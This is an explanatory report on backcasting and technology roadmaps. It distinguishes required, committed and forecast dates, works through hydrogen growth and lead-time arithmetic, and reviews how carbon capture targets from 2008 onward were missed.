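# Backcasting technology roadmaps and the accuracy of their dates

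## What is backcasting, and what does a date on a roadmap claim?

Backcasting is a way of planning that starts from a goal set for a future year and works back to what must be in place, and by when, to reach it. Governments, companies and research institutes use it mostly for changes that take decades, such as moving an energy system off fossil fuels. Many technology roadmaps, which are plans that set technologies, targets and actions on a time axis, take their dates from backcasting. In these roadmaps, "2035" next to a technology is the year by which it must be in place to meet the goal, though a reader may mistake it for an expert's estimate of when the technology will arrive. Nobody can judge how accurate the date was without knowing what its publisher meant by it.

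A traveller with a flight at ten in the morning has to be at the airport by eight, and the drive takes an hour. Working backwards, she has to leave home by seven, which is a backcast. A forecast would start from her habits and the traffic. She tends to leave late and the road is slow on Mondays, so she will probably get there at twenty past eight. An exploratory scenario would describe what she would do if the motorway closed, without estimating how likely that is. The backcast time of seven o'clock doesn't indicate when she is likely to leave, and it would be the same if she had missed her last five flights.

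Researchers draw the same lines by asking what question a study sets out to answer. In the scheme that Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, take over from earlier work, a forecaster wants to know what will happen, the writer of exploratory scenarios what can happen, and the author of a normative study how people can reach a specific target. Backcasting falls wholly under the last heading. Kishita and his co-authors, who have each developed a backcasting method of their own, go further and describe it as "not overlapping at all" with prediction. Their reason is that prediction needs some stability in the system under study, whereas people turn to backcasting when the system itself has to change. If present trends or regular planning would reach the goal anyway, they do not count the exercise as backcasting. (By that standard the traveller is only planning.)

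They add, however, that a backcasting study can still contain elements of prediction. The traveller's one-hour drive is a prediction, and if it is wrong, so is seven o'clock. The separation therefore holds for the date a backcast produces, but much less well for the estimates used to produce it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose annual *World Energy Outlook* supplies many of the dates in climate policy, also states in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) that none of the Outlook's four scenarios is a forecast. That includes the Stated Policies Scenario, which looks most like one because the agency weighs governments' plans against market, infrastructure and financial constraints. Two of the four scenarios are exploratory and aim at no particular outcome. The two normative scenarios are the Net Zero Emissions by 2050 (NZE) Scenario and a new one that leads to universal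 access to electricity by 2035 and to clean cooking by 2040.

### Where the method came from

Backcasting grew out of what planners in the 1960s called normative forecasting. In 1967 Erich Jantsch argued that planners should use normative forecasting to set goals for technological development, on the model of the Apollo programme (Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014, *Back to the Future*). After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the American energy analyst Amory Lovins applied a "backwards-looking analysis" to what he called soft energy paths. These studies took experts' picture of a desirable energy future and examined how feasible it was (Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy, 2006, *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*). In *Energy backcasting* (1982), the Canadian researcher John Robinson gave the name to the procedure of setting policy goals and then determining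 how to meet them.

Robinson set out a fuller method in *Futures under glass* (1990), subtitled "A recipe for people who hate to predict". The method has seven steps and is meant for changes 20 to 100 years ahead. The analyst fixes the objectives, turns them into targets (numerical ones where possible), describes the present system, and lists outside conditions such as population and economic growth. The analyst then builds the scenario, works out the policies and behaviour it would require, and analyses its impacts. If the results conflict with the targets, the analyst goes back and revises. Robinson defines the purpose as establishing whether the future in question is physically feasible and what policy measures would lead to it.

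Dates play a small part in this method. In *Backcasting as a Tool for Sustainable Transport Policy Making*, Geurs and van Wee (2004) criticized Robinson's approach, and most existing backcasting studies, for paying so little attention to the path of events between the base year and the target year. They included such paths in their own study of Dutch transport, partly because replacing a whole vehicle fleet takes at least 15 to 30 years and partly because planners have to start on infrastructure long before anyone uses it.

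Meanwhile, in the early 1990s, Dutch and Swedish researchers began bringing citizens, companies and officials into the exercise, hoping for commitment and follow-up as well as analysis. One Dutch programme on sustainable technology ran for eight years; another, on climate policy, worked back from an 80% cut in greenhouse gases by 2050. Geurs and van Wee, drawing on the Swedish researcher Dreborg, suggest judging backcasting largely as a creative process for finding ideas. By that standard, a backcast that produced good ideas was largely successful even if its date was wrong.

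Technology roadmaps developed separately, in industry. The usual account begins at Motorola, where managers in the mid-1970s wanted to align expensive investments in fast-changing technologies with the products they hoped to sell. Two Motorola employees described the practice in a journal in 1987. In *Technology roadmapping*, Kerr and Phaal trace the origin further back, to NASA, where a 1963 chart was described as "a coarse roadmap of space missions". The chart has no dates, but the accompanying text gave some loose ones, including that crewed flights to Mars or Venus were "probably post-1980". Nobody has yet made such a flight, but the estimate has not been proved wrong because it gave no latest date.

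Kerr and Phaal also show that industrial roadmaps have never followed a single method. In 1997 the European Industrial Research Management Association, a body of corporate research managers, described two ways to draw one. A team can work backwards, by defining a target first and then looking for a way to reach it, or forwards, by building on the technologies it has and letting the targets follow from them. Motorola's roadmaps for emerging technologies contained a forecast of each technology's progress, but the American chip industry's roadmap began as a statement of requirements. Ninety participants in a 1991 workshop had the task of writing roadmaps that, "if followed", would help the industry to world leadership by 2000. A roadmap today may contain dates of either origin, sometimes on the same page.

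### Required, committed and forecast dates

A backcast produces required dates. A required date is the latest date by which something must happen for the goal to be met on time, so it shows which decisions cannot wait. *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, likewise describes backcasting as a way to identify the near-term decisions, such as those on a power grid or a tax system, that keep a long-term goal within reach. A committed date is a date by which a named body has said it will deliver something. A forecast date is a date by which someone expects something to happen, at a stated probability.

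Suppose a country wants no petrol cars on its roads by 2050, and suppose its cars last fifteen years. The milestone, meaning the checkable event that a roadmap places at a date, is the sale of the last new petrol car. With invented numbers, the three kinds of date look like this:

| Kind of date | The milestone in words | What would show the date to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Required | "For the roads to be free of petrol cars by 2050, the last new one must be sold by 2035." | The roads are free of petrol cars by 2050 although sales went on after 2035. |
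| Committed | "The government will end sales of new petrol cars by 2035." | Sales go on after 2035. |
| Forecast | "There is a 50% chance that sales of new petrol cars end by 2043." | No single outcome. Over many such forecasts, far more or far fewer than half come true. |

An analyst can publish all three at once without contradiction, holding that sales must end by 2035, knowing that the government has promised this, and still expecting it to happen in 2043. Governments do miss dates they have committed to. Dutch policy at the start of the 1990s called for road traffic to emit no more carbon dioxide in 2000 than in 1986, but Geurs and van Wee report that emissions from Dutch transport rose by about 30% between 1990 and 2000. The IEA used to run a scenario in which countries met every energy and climate pledge in full and on time. It left that scenario out of the 2025 Outlook because many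 countries had yet to announce or update their targets.

Readers easily mistake a required date for a forecast, because wording such as "by 2035" fits all three rows of the table. Only the clause before the date marks it as required, and that clause is the first thing to be dropped when somebody turns a report into a chart. Staff at the oil company BP praised roadmaps in 1995 for compressing extensive and complex information into a small space, but that leaves little room for conditions. The full report doesn't always supply what the chart leaves out, either. Hughes reviewed the use of scenarios in long-term energy studies and found that the studies typically offered little explanation of the scenario method behind them. The publisher may also not be eager to correct the misreading. Robert Galvin, who ran Motorola, wrote that roadmaps "communicate visions, attract resources from business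 and government", and a date that sounds like an expectation presumably attracts more resources than a conditional one.

Basic probability shows why a required date shouldn't be read as an expected date. Suppose G is the event that the goal is met on time and M is the event that the milestone happens by its required date. If the milestone really is necessary, M happens whenever G does, so P(M) ≥ P(G). A reader who gives the goal a 10% chance can conclude only that the milestone has at least a 10% chance. To treat the required date as the expected date, she would need a separate reason to think the milestone likely, or she would have to more or less assume that the goal will be met, which a backcast leaves open.

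Even this minimal claim holds only for a particular route and set of conditions. The IEA says of its own net-zero pathway that there are various paths to the same objectives, and a milestone required on one may not be required on another. Timelines can also vary with the surrounding conditions. Kok and colleagues (2011), working with stakeholders on the future of Europe's water, wrote four exploratory scenarios and then backcast within each, which gave them four timelines.

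### When is a required date wrong?

A required date can be inaccurate even if backcasting has nothing to do with prediction. The statement that the last petrol car must be sold by 2035 is a conditional claim about the world, and it may be false. People also make plans, spend money and judge governments by such dates, so it is fair to compare the dates with events. "Accurate" covers four separate tests here, and a date may pass one and fail another.

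The simplest test of a roadmap date is whether the milestone happened on time. Slip is the time between a milestone's first published date and its actual or latest expected date, so a plant first announced for 2020 and now expected in 2027 has a slip of seven years. Slip has to be counted from the first date because roadmap makers revise their roadmaps (the European managers' association called a roadmap a "living document"), and anyone who counts from the newest edition will find hardly any delay. For milestones that are quantities, the better measure is the ratio of the amount delivered by the date to the amount the roadmap required. If a roadmap required ten million tonnes and two million were delivered, the ratio is 0.2.

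The ratio and the slip can give very different impressions of the same shortfall. If deliveries keep growing by a fraction g each year, a ratio r at the required date implies a slip of ln(1/r) / ln(1 + g) years. A technology that has reached half the required quantity is one year late if deliveries double every year, but about ten years late if they grow by 7% a year. Neither measure shows that the backcast was mistaken, because its calculation of what was needed by that date may still have been correct.

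Her arithmetic comes under the test of necessity, which is whether the goal was reached without the milestone. If she leaves at twenty past seven and catches the plane in the ordinary way, seven o'clock was never the latest time. This is the only one of the four tests that can refute a required date as a requirement, but it is slow. Nobody can complete it for a 2050 goal before 2050, although evidence may build up earlier if another technology starts to do the job. The test also can't count against a date when both the milestone and the goal are missed, because that outcome is consistent with the roadmap's warning. Required dates attached to goals that the world keeps missing will therefore never fail this test, however badly the dates were chosen.

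Robinson wanted to know about feasibility, meaning whether a path to the milestone existed when the date was published. If something takes twelve years to build and the roadmap allows eight, the date was wrong from the start. Past rates of change offer a rougher check, and the IEA built its energy-access scenario on the best examples of rapid historical progress. Hindsight is a poor guide, because a path that nobody took may still have been open. Feasibility also depends on which constraints count. Geurs and van Wee concluded that the Netherlands could meet its 2030 transport criteria only with a substantial increase in technological development, stringent changes in behaviour and a shift in economic structures at international level. They added that acting in time would probably require radical change in how Dutch policy was made. Strictly speaking, they found the criteria feasible, though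 a reader could fairly take the finding as discouraging.

The last test is influence, or whether the date changed what people did. This is close to the main purpose of the participatory school, and Kishita and colleagues list the outcomes to look for, including changed decisions inside organisations, follow-up work, unplanned spin-offs and public awareness of alternatives to the forecast future. Little such influence has been documented. Wilson and colleagues describe backcasting as often only weakly linked to present policy-making. In *Looking back on looking forward*, the European Environment Agency warns that even well-made scenarios fail to affect policy when they present irrelevant information, lack the support of the people who matter or fit poorly into the organisations meant to use them. The Agency also says there is too little research on the subject. Influence is hard to establish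 because it depends on what people would have done had nobody published the date. Influence also complicates the test of punctuality. If a government acts because of a required date, the milestone may arrive on time and make the date look like a good forecast, even though meeting it was unlikely when the date was published.

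## How does a backcasting study work out its dates?

Analysts who backcast a whole energy system first choose an end state and the year it should be reached, then turn the end state into quantities. From that year they subtract the lifetime of the equipment already in use, and they fit a growth path for whatever replaces it. Then they subtract the time that demonstration, permits and construction take, which gives the latest year in which work can start.

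### The goal and its quantities

The goal is an input to the calculation. According to the IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025), the presidency of the COP26 climate conference asked the agency in 2021 what limiting global warming to 1.5°C would mean for the energy sector, and the agency built the NZE Scenario in response. The scenario's goal is net zero carbon dioxide emissions from energy in 2050. Earlier IEA scenarios used the same year for easier goals. In a 2006 scenario, emissions returned to their 2005 level by 2050, and in a 2008 scenario they halved. If the goal gets harder but the year stays the same, the steps in between have to happen earlier or faster.

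The IEA used its energy models to break the end state of its 2021 roadmap, net zero emissions by 2050, into more than 400 milestones. *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net zero emissions by 2050*, which announced the roadmap, lists some of the strictest. Investment in new fossil fuel supply projects was to stop from the day of publication, along with final decisions to build new coal plants without carbon capture. Sales of new passenger cars with combustion engines were to end by 2035, and the world's electricity sector was to reach net zero by 2040.

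To date a milestone for a fuel, the analyst also has to say how much of the fuel the end state requires. In 2024 the world produced about 0.7 million tonnes (Mt) of low-emissions hydrogen, which is hydrogen made with low-carbon electricity, or from fossil fuels with carbon capture. Argus Media's *Global hydrogen output far below net-zero needs* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition of the NZE Scenario requires 123 Mt in 2035 and 376 Mt in 2050. Of the 123 Mt, about 49 Mt goes into hydrogen-based fuels such as ammonia and synthetic kerosene, 41 Mt goes directly to factories, vehicles and other final users, 21 Mt goes to power stations, and most of the rest goes to oil refineries. Each of these amounts depends on buyers choosing hydrogen over the alternatives, so the requirement shrinks if, for example, shipowners settle on another fuel.

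### Subtracting lifetimes

Equipment that people buy shortly before the goal year will still be running when the year arrives. The simplest rule for avoiding this is

*last sale year = goal year − lifetime.*

Subtracting a car's lifetime of 15 years from 2050 gives 2035, the IEA's date for ending sales of combustion cars. If a gas boiler lasts 25 years, the last one would have to be sold in 2025.

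The rule assumes that every car is scrapped at exactly fifteen years old. If lifetimes instead average fifteen years with a standard deviation of four, half the cars sold in 2035 will still be on the road in the goal year, 2050. If every car sold up to 2035 had a petrol engine, and sales were steady, about a tenth of the fleet would still run on petrol in 2050. To get that share below 1%, petrol car sales would have to end in about 2029. A roadmap can keep 2035 as the end date only if electric cars have already taken much of the market before then, or if governments pay or force owners to scrap old cars.

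The rule doesn't give a usable date for coal plants. A plant that lasts forty years and has to be gone by 2040 should have opened no later than 2000. When subtracting the lifetime gives a year that has already passed, the analyst must assume that owners will close plants early or fit them with carbon capture. The IEA dated its ban on new coal decisions from the day it published the roadmap, which is the earliest date a roadmap can set.

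Lifetimes also limit how fast customers can take up hydrogen. In the 2025 NZE Scenario, hydrogen-based fuels meet around 30% of shipping's energy demand by 2035. If ships last 25 years and the fleet stays the same size, owners replace about 4% of it a year, or 44% between 2024 and 2035. Unless owners convert existing ships, roughly two-thirds of the ships delivered in those years would have to run on these fuels.

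### Fitting a growth path

The replacement has to grow fast enough to be there when the old equipment goes. Its average growth rate has to be

*required growth = (final quantity / initial quantity)^(1/years) − 1.*

For hydrogen, (123/0.7)^(1/11) − 1 comes to 0.60, so production has to rise by about 60% a year for eleven years. This rate combines two quite different industries. Electrolysis, which splits water with electricity, produced about 0.1 Mt in 2024 and has to produce 92 Mt in 2035, a rise of 86% a year. Because the starting figure is so small and is rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Production of hydrogen from fossil fuels with carbon capture has to rise by only about 45% a year.

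The same formula, solved for time, gives the date that follows from any growth rate:

*years = ln(final quantity / initial quantity) / ln(1 + growth).*

At 25% a year, production takes 23 years to reach 123 Mt, in about 2047, twelve years after the required date. Growth is slightly faster in the IEA's Current Policies Scenario, which assumes no changes to existing policies. Production there reaches about 11 Mt in 2035, which works out at 28% a year.

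Changing one input at a time shows which of them matters most:

| Change to the hydrogen calculation | When production reaches the target |
|---|---|
| None (0.7 Mt in 2024, target 123 Mt, growth 60% a year) | 2035 |
| Target halved to 61.5 Mt | 1.5 years earlier |
| Starting quantity doubled to 1.4 Mt | 1.5 years earlier |
| Growth begins two years late | 2 years later |
| Growth of 50% a year | 1.7 years later |
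| Growth of 40% a year | 4.4 years later |
| Growth of 25% a year | 12 years later |

The growth rate moves the date by far the most. The two quantities sit inside a logarithm, so an error of a factor of two in either shifts the date by only one doubling time, which at 60% growth is a year and a half. Taking power stations off the list of users would cut the requirement by a sixth and gain about five months. An analyst can therefore be badly wrong about how much hydrogen the world needs and still be nearly right about the date, provided that the growth rate is right. (For the car date it is the lifetime that matters, and each year added to the lifetime brings the last sale forward by a year.)

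When production stalls, the growth rate needed to reach a later target rises. The IEA's *Net Zero Roadmap* (2023) required production to grow from about 1 Mt in 2022 to 150 Mt in 2035, or 47% a year on these rounded figures. The 2025 edition requires 60% a year to reach a smaller quantity, because production had hardly increased in the meantime.

### The S-shaped curve

No industry grows by 60% a year for ever. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped path, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the market fills up. The usual formula for such a path is the logistic curve,

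*Q(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀))),*

where Q is the quantity in year t, K is the level at which growth stops, b sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the year in which the quantity reaches half of K. At any moment, production grows at the rate b(1 − Q/K). While Q is tiny this is almost equal to b, and as Q approaches K it falls towards zero.

The hydrogen figures in the NZE Scenario follow an S-curve. Production rises by 60% a year until it reaches 123 Mt in 2035, then by less than 8% a year to reach 376 Mt in 2050. A logistic curve through the three published figures levels off almost exactly at 376 Mt. It starts with growth of about 66% a year and is steepest between 2036 and 2037, when it adds about 47 Mt in a year. The world used 95 Mt of hydrogen of all kinds in 2022.

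The same goal year allows different intermediate dates. Production could rise from 0.7 Mt in 2024 to 376 Mt in 2050 by growing at a steady rate of only 27% a year, but it would then pass 123 Mt in 2045 instead of 2035. The ten-year difference comes from a separate decision to act early. Acting early makes sense in climate studies because carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so emissions along the way count as well as those in the final year. But analysts still have a good deal of choice about the path. The 2025 NZE Scenario still reaches net zero in 2050, although its near-term emissions are higher than in earlier editions and warming peaks at over 1.6°C.

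A constant growth rate also hides what happens early on. A young industry may spend years on trial plants and competing designs before its output climbs at any steady rate. Researchers call this the formative phase. Bento and Wilson, in *Formative Phase Lengths for a Sample of Energy Technologies*, use a set of indicators to estimate how long it lasts, which suggests that its end is hard to identify. If hydrogen production stayed at 0.7 Mt until 2027, it would have to grow by 91% a year to reach 123 Mt by 2035. If it stayed there until 2030, it would have to nearly triple every year. A roadmap that assumes one growth rate from 2024 to 2035 makes no allowance for these slow years, which are most likely to come right at the beginning.

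### Subtracting lead times

Hydrogen that reaches customers in 2035 comes from plants that somebody decided to build years earlier. The rule here is

*latest decision year = required date − lead time,*

where the lead time is the time from a decision to act until the thing decided on works. Suppose that permits take two years and construction takes three. Investors then have until 2030 to decide on the last of the plants for 2035. On a path of 60% growth, however, the plants running in 2030 produce only about 12 Mt. By then investors must have committed themselves to plants for all 123 Mt, so they have to order nine-tenths of the industry before they can see it working. In general, the share already running at the time of the last decision is 1/(1 + growth)^(lead time). At 25% growth it would be about a third, and investors could learn much more from the plants that came before.

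New designs need a demonstration plant first. If building and testing one takes four years, the full sequence lasts nine years instead of five. Work on a plant that opens in 2035 then has to begin in 2026, and work on one that opens in 2030 should have begun in 2021, so the early part of the growth path can only come from designs that already work.

Some analysts limit a study mostly to available technology from the start. Giurco, Cohen and colleagues (2011) did this in *Backcasting energy futures using industrial ecology*, which worked back from 2050 for the Latrobe Valley, a coal-mining region near Melbourne. They did so partly because they expected local people and companies to find such futures more realistic. They also thought that introducing radically new technology and a new way of organising industry at the same time would increase the risks.

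The latest start date is the goal year minus the lifetime of the old equipment, the years its replacement needs to grow, and the lead time. In the earlier example, the country has to sell its last new petrol car by 2035. Suppose electric cars make up 5% of sales there and the total market stays the same size. If electric car sales can grow by 25% a year, they need about thirteen years to fill the market. If new factories take four years to build, the first orders have to go out in about 2018, 32 years before the 2050 goal. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

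### Dates from models and dates from workshops

Few analysts do these sums by hand for every part of an energy system. Many use a cost-minimising model. They enter the cost, efficiency and lifetime of each technology, the demand for heat, transport and other services, and a limit on emissions. The computer then searches for the cheapest combination of technologies that meets the demand and stays within the limit. In its simplest form, it minimises the sum

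*Σ c(i,t) · x(i,t) / (1 + r)^t,*

where x(i,t) is the amount of technology i in use in year t, c(i,t) is its cost per unit, and r is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less. The required date for a technology is the year in which it reaches a given level in the cheapest solution.

These dates are less certain than they look because they depend on costs in 2040, which nobody knows. The model selects the cheapest option, so a small change in one cost can move a technology by years or remove it from the solution. Discounting also favours leaving expensive steps until late. At 5% a year, a dollar spent in 2050 counts as 28 cents in 2024. Without limits, the model may also replace an entire industry from one period to the next, so modellers commonly cap how fast each technology can grow. If a technology is growing at its cap, the growth formula sets its date, using a rate the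 modeller entered.

Workshops produce dates in another way. *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I* (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008) describes a British study that worked back from a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. The research team began with eight pictures of the energy system in 2050. Britain used 90 million tonnes of oil equivalent in the lowest-energy picture and 330 million in the highest, compared with about 170 million at the time. The team used a spreadsheet to apply an average annual change to each of fifteen sectors, compounded over the 48 years from 2002. If emissions in 2050 came out too high, the team adjusted the picture and tried again. The average doesn't show when changes happen within those 48 years, and the team noted that different rates could dominate in different periods. Twenty invited experts then reviewed the drafts, and the team continued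 with four of them.

The team recruited another group of twenty for the backcast, mostly from organisations responsible for delivering energy policy. Starting from each picture of 2050, the participants identified "critical factors" for 2015 and 2030, meaning the changes in technology, behaviour or infrastructure that the country would need to get there. They picked out the most important ones, worked out what each would involve, and proposed policies to bring it about. For the picture with the highest energy demand, they looked at how to build nuclear power on a large scale, including where to put the plants and how to license them. The team didn't have the resources to let the participants finish, so it wrote the remaining pathways itself.

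In that study, 2015 and 2030 were checkpoints, and the participants listed factors under each. A factor listed under 2030 might be due in 2022 or 2029, so the method is much coarser than a model. But officials who have sat through planning disputes can allow for them, while a table of costs leaves them out. A workshop can't be rerun with one assumption changed, so an outsider has little chance of finding out which belief produced which date. Giurco and colleagues note that backcasting in general may overstate people's ability and will to bring about the chosen future. This applies whether a computer or a group of officials works backwards from that future.

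### Checking a date against history

This arithmetic doesn't show whether hydrogen production can grow by 60% a year. To judge that, researchers look at how long earlier technologies took to get from invention to wide use, and how fast they grew once they had started.

Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, studied the history of a range of technologies for supplying and using energy, and found that they took between 20 and almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread deployment. People tend to expect a shorter time. *How long does energy innovation take*, an explainer from the Irish university UCC, reports that some of UCC's energy engineering students guessed eight to ten years for a new technology to win 20% of its market. If a roadmap needs a technology that is still in the laboratory to be in wide use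 within fifteen years, that is faster than any technology in Gross and colleagues' sample. The comparison is less helpful for a technology that is already partway there. People have been splitting water with electricity for more than two hundred years, far longer than any technology in the sample took to spread, yet electrolysis supplied almost none of the world's hydrogen in 2024.

Growth rates give a better test in that case. In *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022) asked what would happen if the world's capacity to make hydrogen by electrolysis grew as fast as wind and solar power had, the fastest-growing energy technologies they could find. They simulated thousands of S-shaped growth paths, varying the uncertain parameters, to estimate the probability of each outcome. Even at those growth rates, they found at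 least a 75% chance that green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity, would supply less than 1% of final energy through 2030 in the European Union and through 2035 worldwide.

The team compared these paths with what the NZE Scenario required. In the trade magazine H2-international, they put the world's electrolyser capacity at about 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2021 and the requirement for 2050 at 3,670 gigawatts, some 6,000 times as much. Reaching it would take steady growth of about 35% a year for 29 years. The nearer targets required faster growth. In their Carbon Brief guest post, *Can ‘green hydrogen’ grow fast enough for 1.5C?*, the researchers assumed that developers would complete 30% of the projects then at the feasibility-study stage by 2024, as planned. Capacity would still have to double every year afterwards to reach the 2030 target, and no energy technology had ever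 grown that fast. The 2025 NZE Scenario needs electrolysis to grow by 86% a year, which is also close to doubling. The historical comparison is a strong reason to doubt that the 2035 quantity will arrive on time, but it doesn't prove that it can't.

One reason is that wind and solar power grew in peacetime markets with ordinary subsidies. Odenweller and colleagues write, in a passage quoted by pv magazine, that emergency-like policies could bring substantially higher growth. The news site Renewable Carbon lists the precedents they had in mind, including American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, nuclear power in France, high-speed rail in China, and smartphones. These examples show that industries can grow faster than solar power did, though most of them had advantages that hydrogen does not yet have. The wartime factories had a government that would buy everything they made.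 Smartphones came in small identical units and needed little coordination between industries.

The answer also depends on what counts as a transition. *Historical energy transitions* puts the fastest change within any single sector at thirty years, and finds that complete transitions took much longer. In 2016 Benjamin Sovacool argued that transitions can happen much faster. *How Long Will It Take?*, Elektor Magazine's summary of his article, reports that ten transitions, which together affected almost a billion people, took between one and sixteen years. Kuwait switched to oil and electricity, and the Netherlands to natural gas, in about a decade. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, a reply by Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), objects, as its title suggests, that these cases aren't comparable with the slower ones. Kuwait is one small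 country, and some of Sovacool's other quick cases, such as cookstoves and air conditioners, are single products. Countries that switch late can also buy equipment that others spent decades developing. Sovacool's cases are useful for judging how soon one government can act once a technology is ready, but they are little help in dating a milestone for the whole world.

The historical record also makes technologies seem to spread faster than they did, because it leaves out those that stalled. Gross and colleagues measured the time to widespread deployment, which excludes any technology that never got that far. *Historical Diffusion and Growth of Energy Technologies* (Wilson, 2012) likewise deals with technologies that spread widely during the twentieth century. An analyst who compares hydrogen with wind and solar power has chosen two technologies that succeeded, and one whose success is still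 in doubt may well do worse.

Finally, a growth curve for one machine leaves out the other things the machine depends on. Odenweller and colleagues used electrolysers to represent the whole hydrogen industry, but acknowledged that demand, pipelines and renewable electricity also matter. They describe a "three-sided chicken-and-egg problem", in which producers wait for customers, customers wait for supply, and both wait for someone to build the infrastructure. Solar panels mostly fed into existing grids that already had customers, so their growth rate reflects little of this kind of delay.

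## What happened when the technology came late or not at all?

Carbon capture has been missing its target dates for longer than hydrogen has, so researchers have had more time to find out why. When politicians first set dates for it in 2008, companies had for years been stripping carbon dioxide out of gas streams, sending it through pipelines and injecting it into rock, but hardly anyone had combined these steps at the scale of a power station.

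### The carbon capture goals and what got built

In June 2008 the European Union's heads of government asked for a scheme to have up to 12 commercial power stations with carbon capture running by 2015, according to the European Court of Auditors' *Demonstrating carbon capture and storage and innovative renewables at commercial scale* (2018). A month later the leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, pledged to "strongly support" the launch of 20 large demonstration projects worldwide by 2010, so that broad deployment could begin by 2020. The US government planned to sponsor ten of the projects at coal-fired power stations, but Physics Today's *G8 nations commit to building a score of CO2 sequestration demonstration projects* (2008) warned that Congress could block the money.

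The IEA's 2009 *Technology Roadmap* on carbon capture, one of the roadmaps the G8 had requested, started from a goal of halving energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and used a cost-minimising model to work back from it. On the cheapest path, the world needed 100 large projects capturing about 300 Mt of carbon dioxide a year by 2020, then 850 projects by 2030 and 3,400 by 2050. The model could also halve emissions without capture, but at a 70% higher cost. The dates were therefore required only for the cheapest route, and the world could miss them and still meet the goal.

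| Goal | Due | In place at the due date |
|---|---|---|
| G8: 20 large demonstration projects launched | 2010 | Five in operation, all older than the pledge, and one new project on its way to construction |
| EU: up to 12 commercial power stations with capture | 2015 | None |
| IEA: 100 large projects | 2020 | 21 |
| IEA: about 300 Mt captured a year | 2020 | Capacity for about 40 Mt |
| IEA: 38 of the projects at power stations, capturing 130 Mt | 2020 | Two, with capacity for 2.4 Mt |

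The G8's 2008 goal of launching 20 carbon capture projects by 2010 was the first to fail. Shortly before the 2010 summit, Eco-Business' *Global carbon capture plans lag climate target* reported that none of the five existing projects covered the full chain from a coal or gas power station to underground storage. In a report to the same summit, the IEA and two partner organisations estimated that governments' commitments would help launch between 19 and 43 projects by 2020, a decade after the original date. Yet the G8 Research Group's *Climate Change* assessment gave six of the nine members full marks on this pledge. The leaders had promised only to support the launches, which a government can do even if no project is built.

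The IEA's *CCUS in Clean Energy Transitions* (2020) reports that carbon capture capacity had reached 13% of the agency's own target for 2020. Only 15 of the 21 facilities it lists had opened since 2010. Sixteen of the 21 supplied carbon dioxide to oil fields, where operators inject it to force out more oil. About two-thirds of the capacity was at natural gas plants, which usually have to remove carbon dioxide before they can sell the gas. The two power stations were Boundary Dam in Canada and Petra Nova in Texas, and Petra Nova's owners had switched off its capture unit in May 2020 after the oil price collapsed. Petra Nova was also the only American coal plant on the list, although the US government had planned ten such plants twelve years earlier.

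A check in 2015 would have given little warning of this, because at least 14 projects were running by then and the roadmap required 18. The roadmap then required growth of 41% a year to get from 18 projects to 100 in the next five years, but only seven more opened in that time.

The Global CCS Institute's *Global Status of CCS 2026* (2026) counts 113 commercial projects in operation on 31 July 2026. By that count, the world has now reached the 100 projects the roadmap required for 2020, at most six years late. But their combined capacity is 68 Mt a year, less than a quarter of what the roadmap required for 2020, because they average 0.6 Mt each and the roadmap assumed 3 Mt. Counts also vary with the definition of a project. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on carbon capture, which relies on the IEA's database, gives 75 projects for February 2026 but a similar capacity, 62.5 Mt.

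The consultancy DNV says in NS Energy's *The Turning Point* that operating carbon capture projects have on average performed below their rated capacity, and it puts the amount captured and stored at 41 Mt a year. According to Imperial College London's *First complete record of global underground CO₂ storage gives hope during COP30*, operators stored a total of just over 383 Mt between 1996 and 2024. The hundred projects in the 2009 roadmap would have captured that much in about 15 months.

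From 2020 to the middle of 2026, capacity grew by about 9% a year. At that rate it would reach 300 Mt in about 2043, 23 years late. Companies are building another 56 Mt. If all of it opened by the middle of 2030 and growth continued at that faster pace, capacity would reach 300 Mt in about 2036. DNV forecasts 1,300 Mt a year for 2050, while the 2009 roadmap required over 10,000 Mt. Delivery would then be about 13% of the requirement, the same share as in 2020.

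### Why so many capture projects failed

Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021), in *What went wrong?*, followed 263 capture projects from 1995 to 2018 to find what made owners more likely to cancel or suspend them. Each additional million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk by nearly half, and more than three-quarters of the projects above 0.3 Mt a year failed. The roadmap depended on large projects, averaging 3 Mt a year, which were the kind least likely to survive. If the relation between size and risk holds across the whole range, a project of that size ran over three times the risk of a small pilot.

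*Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) uses statistical analysis and expert judgement to study 39 American projects, more than 80% of which had failed. Capital cost, the maturity of the technology and the credibility of expected revenue best distinguished the successes from the failures. For example, revenue from a contract to sell carbon dioxide to an oil company is much more credible than a subsidy that a future government might grant.

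Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage and the requirements of climate targets*, measured failure in tonnes and found that nearly 90% of the capacity companies had planned in the first wave of enthusiasm never materialised. This is higher than most failure rates based on numbers of projects, as one would expect if the biggest projects fail most often. The rate in tonnes is the better one for estimating how much carbon dioxide a list of announced projects will capture.

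The same researchers estimated that capacity could reach about 370 Mt a year by 2030 if companies doubled their plans between 2023 and 2025 and the failure rate fell by half. Plans for 2030 were already about eight times existing capacity. In the IEA's 2026 update of its project database, total potential capacity is around 425 Mt, much the same as a year earlier, so plans have not doubled.

Money ran out for carbon capture projects in Europe. In 2009 the EU launched a recovery programme that granted €1 billion to six of them. By the end of 2017 it had paid out €424 million, and the European Court of Auditors found that only one project, in Spain, had been completed, and it consisted of pilot facilities far below commercial size. The applicants had counted on a carbon price of €20 to €40 per tonne, which they would not have to pay on the carbon dioxide they stored. One calculated that it would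 need a price of €65 to €90 to break even. The price fell from about €15 in 2010 to about €7.50 in 2011.

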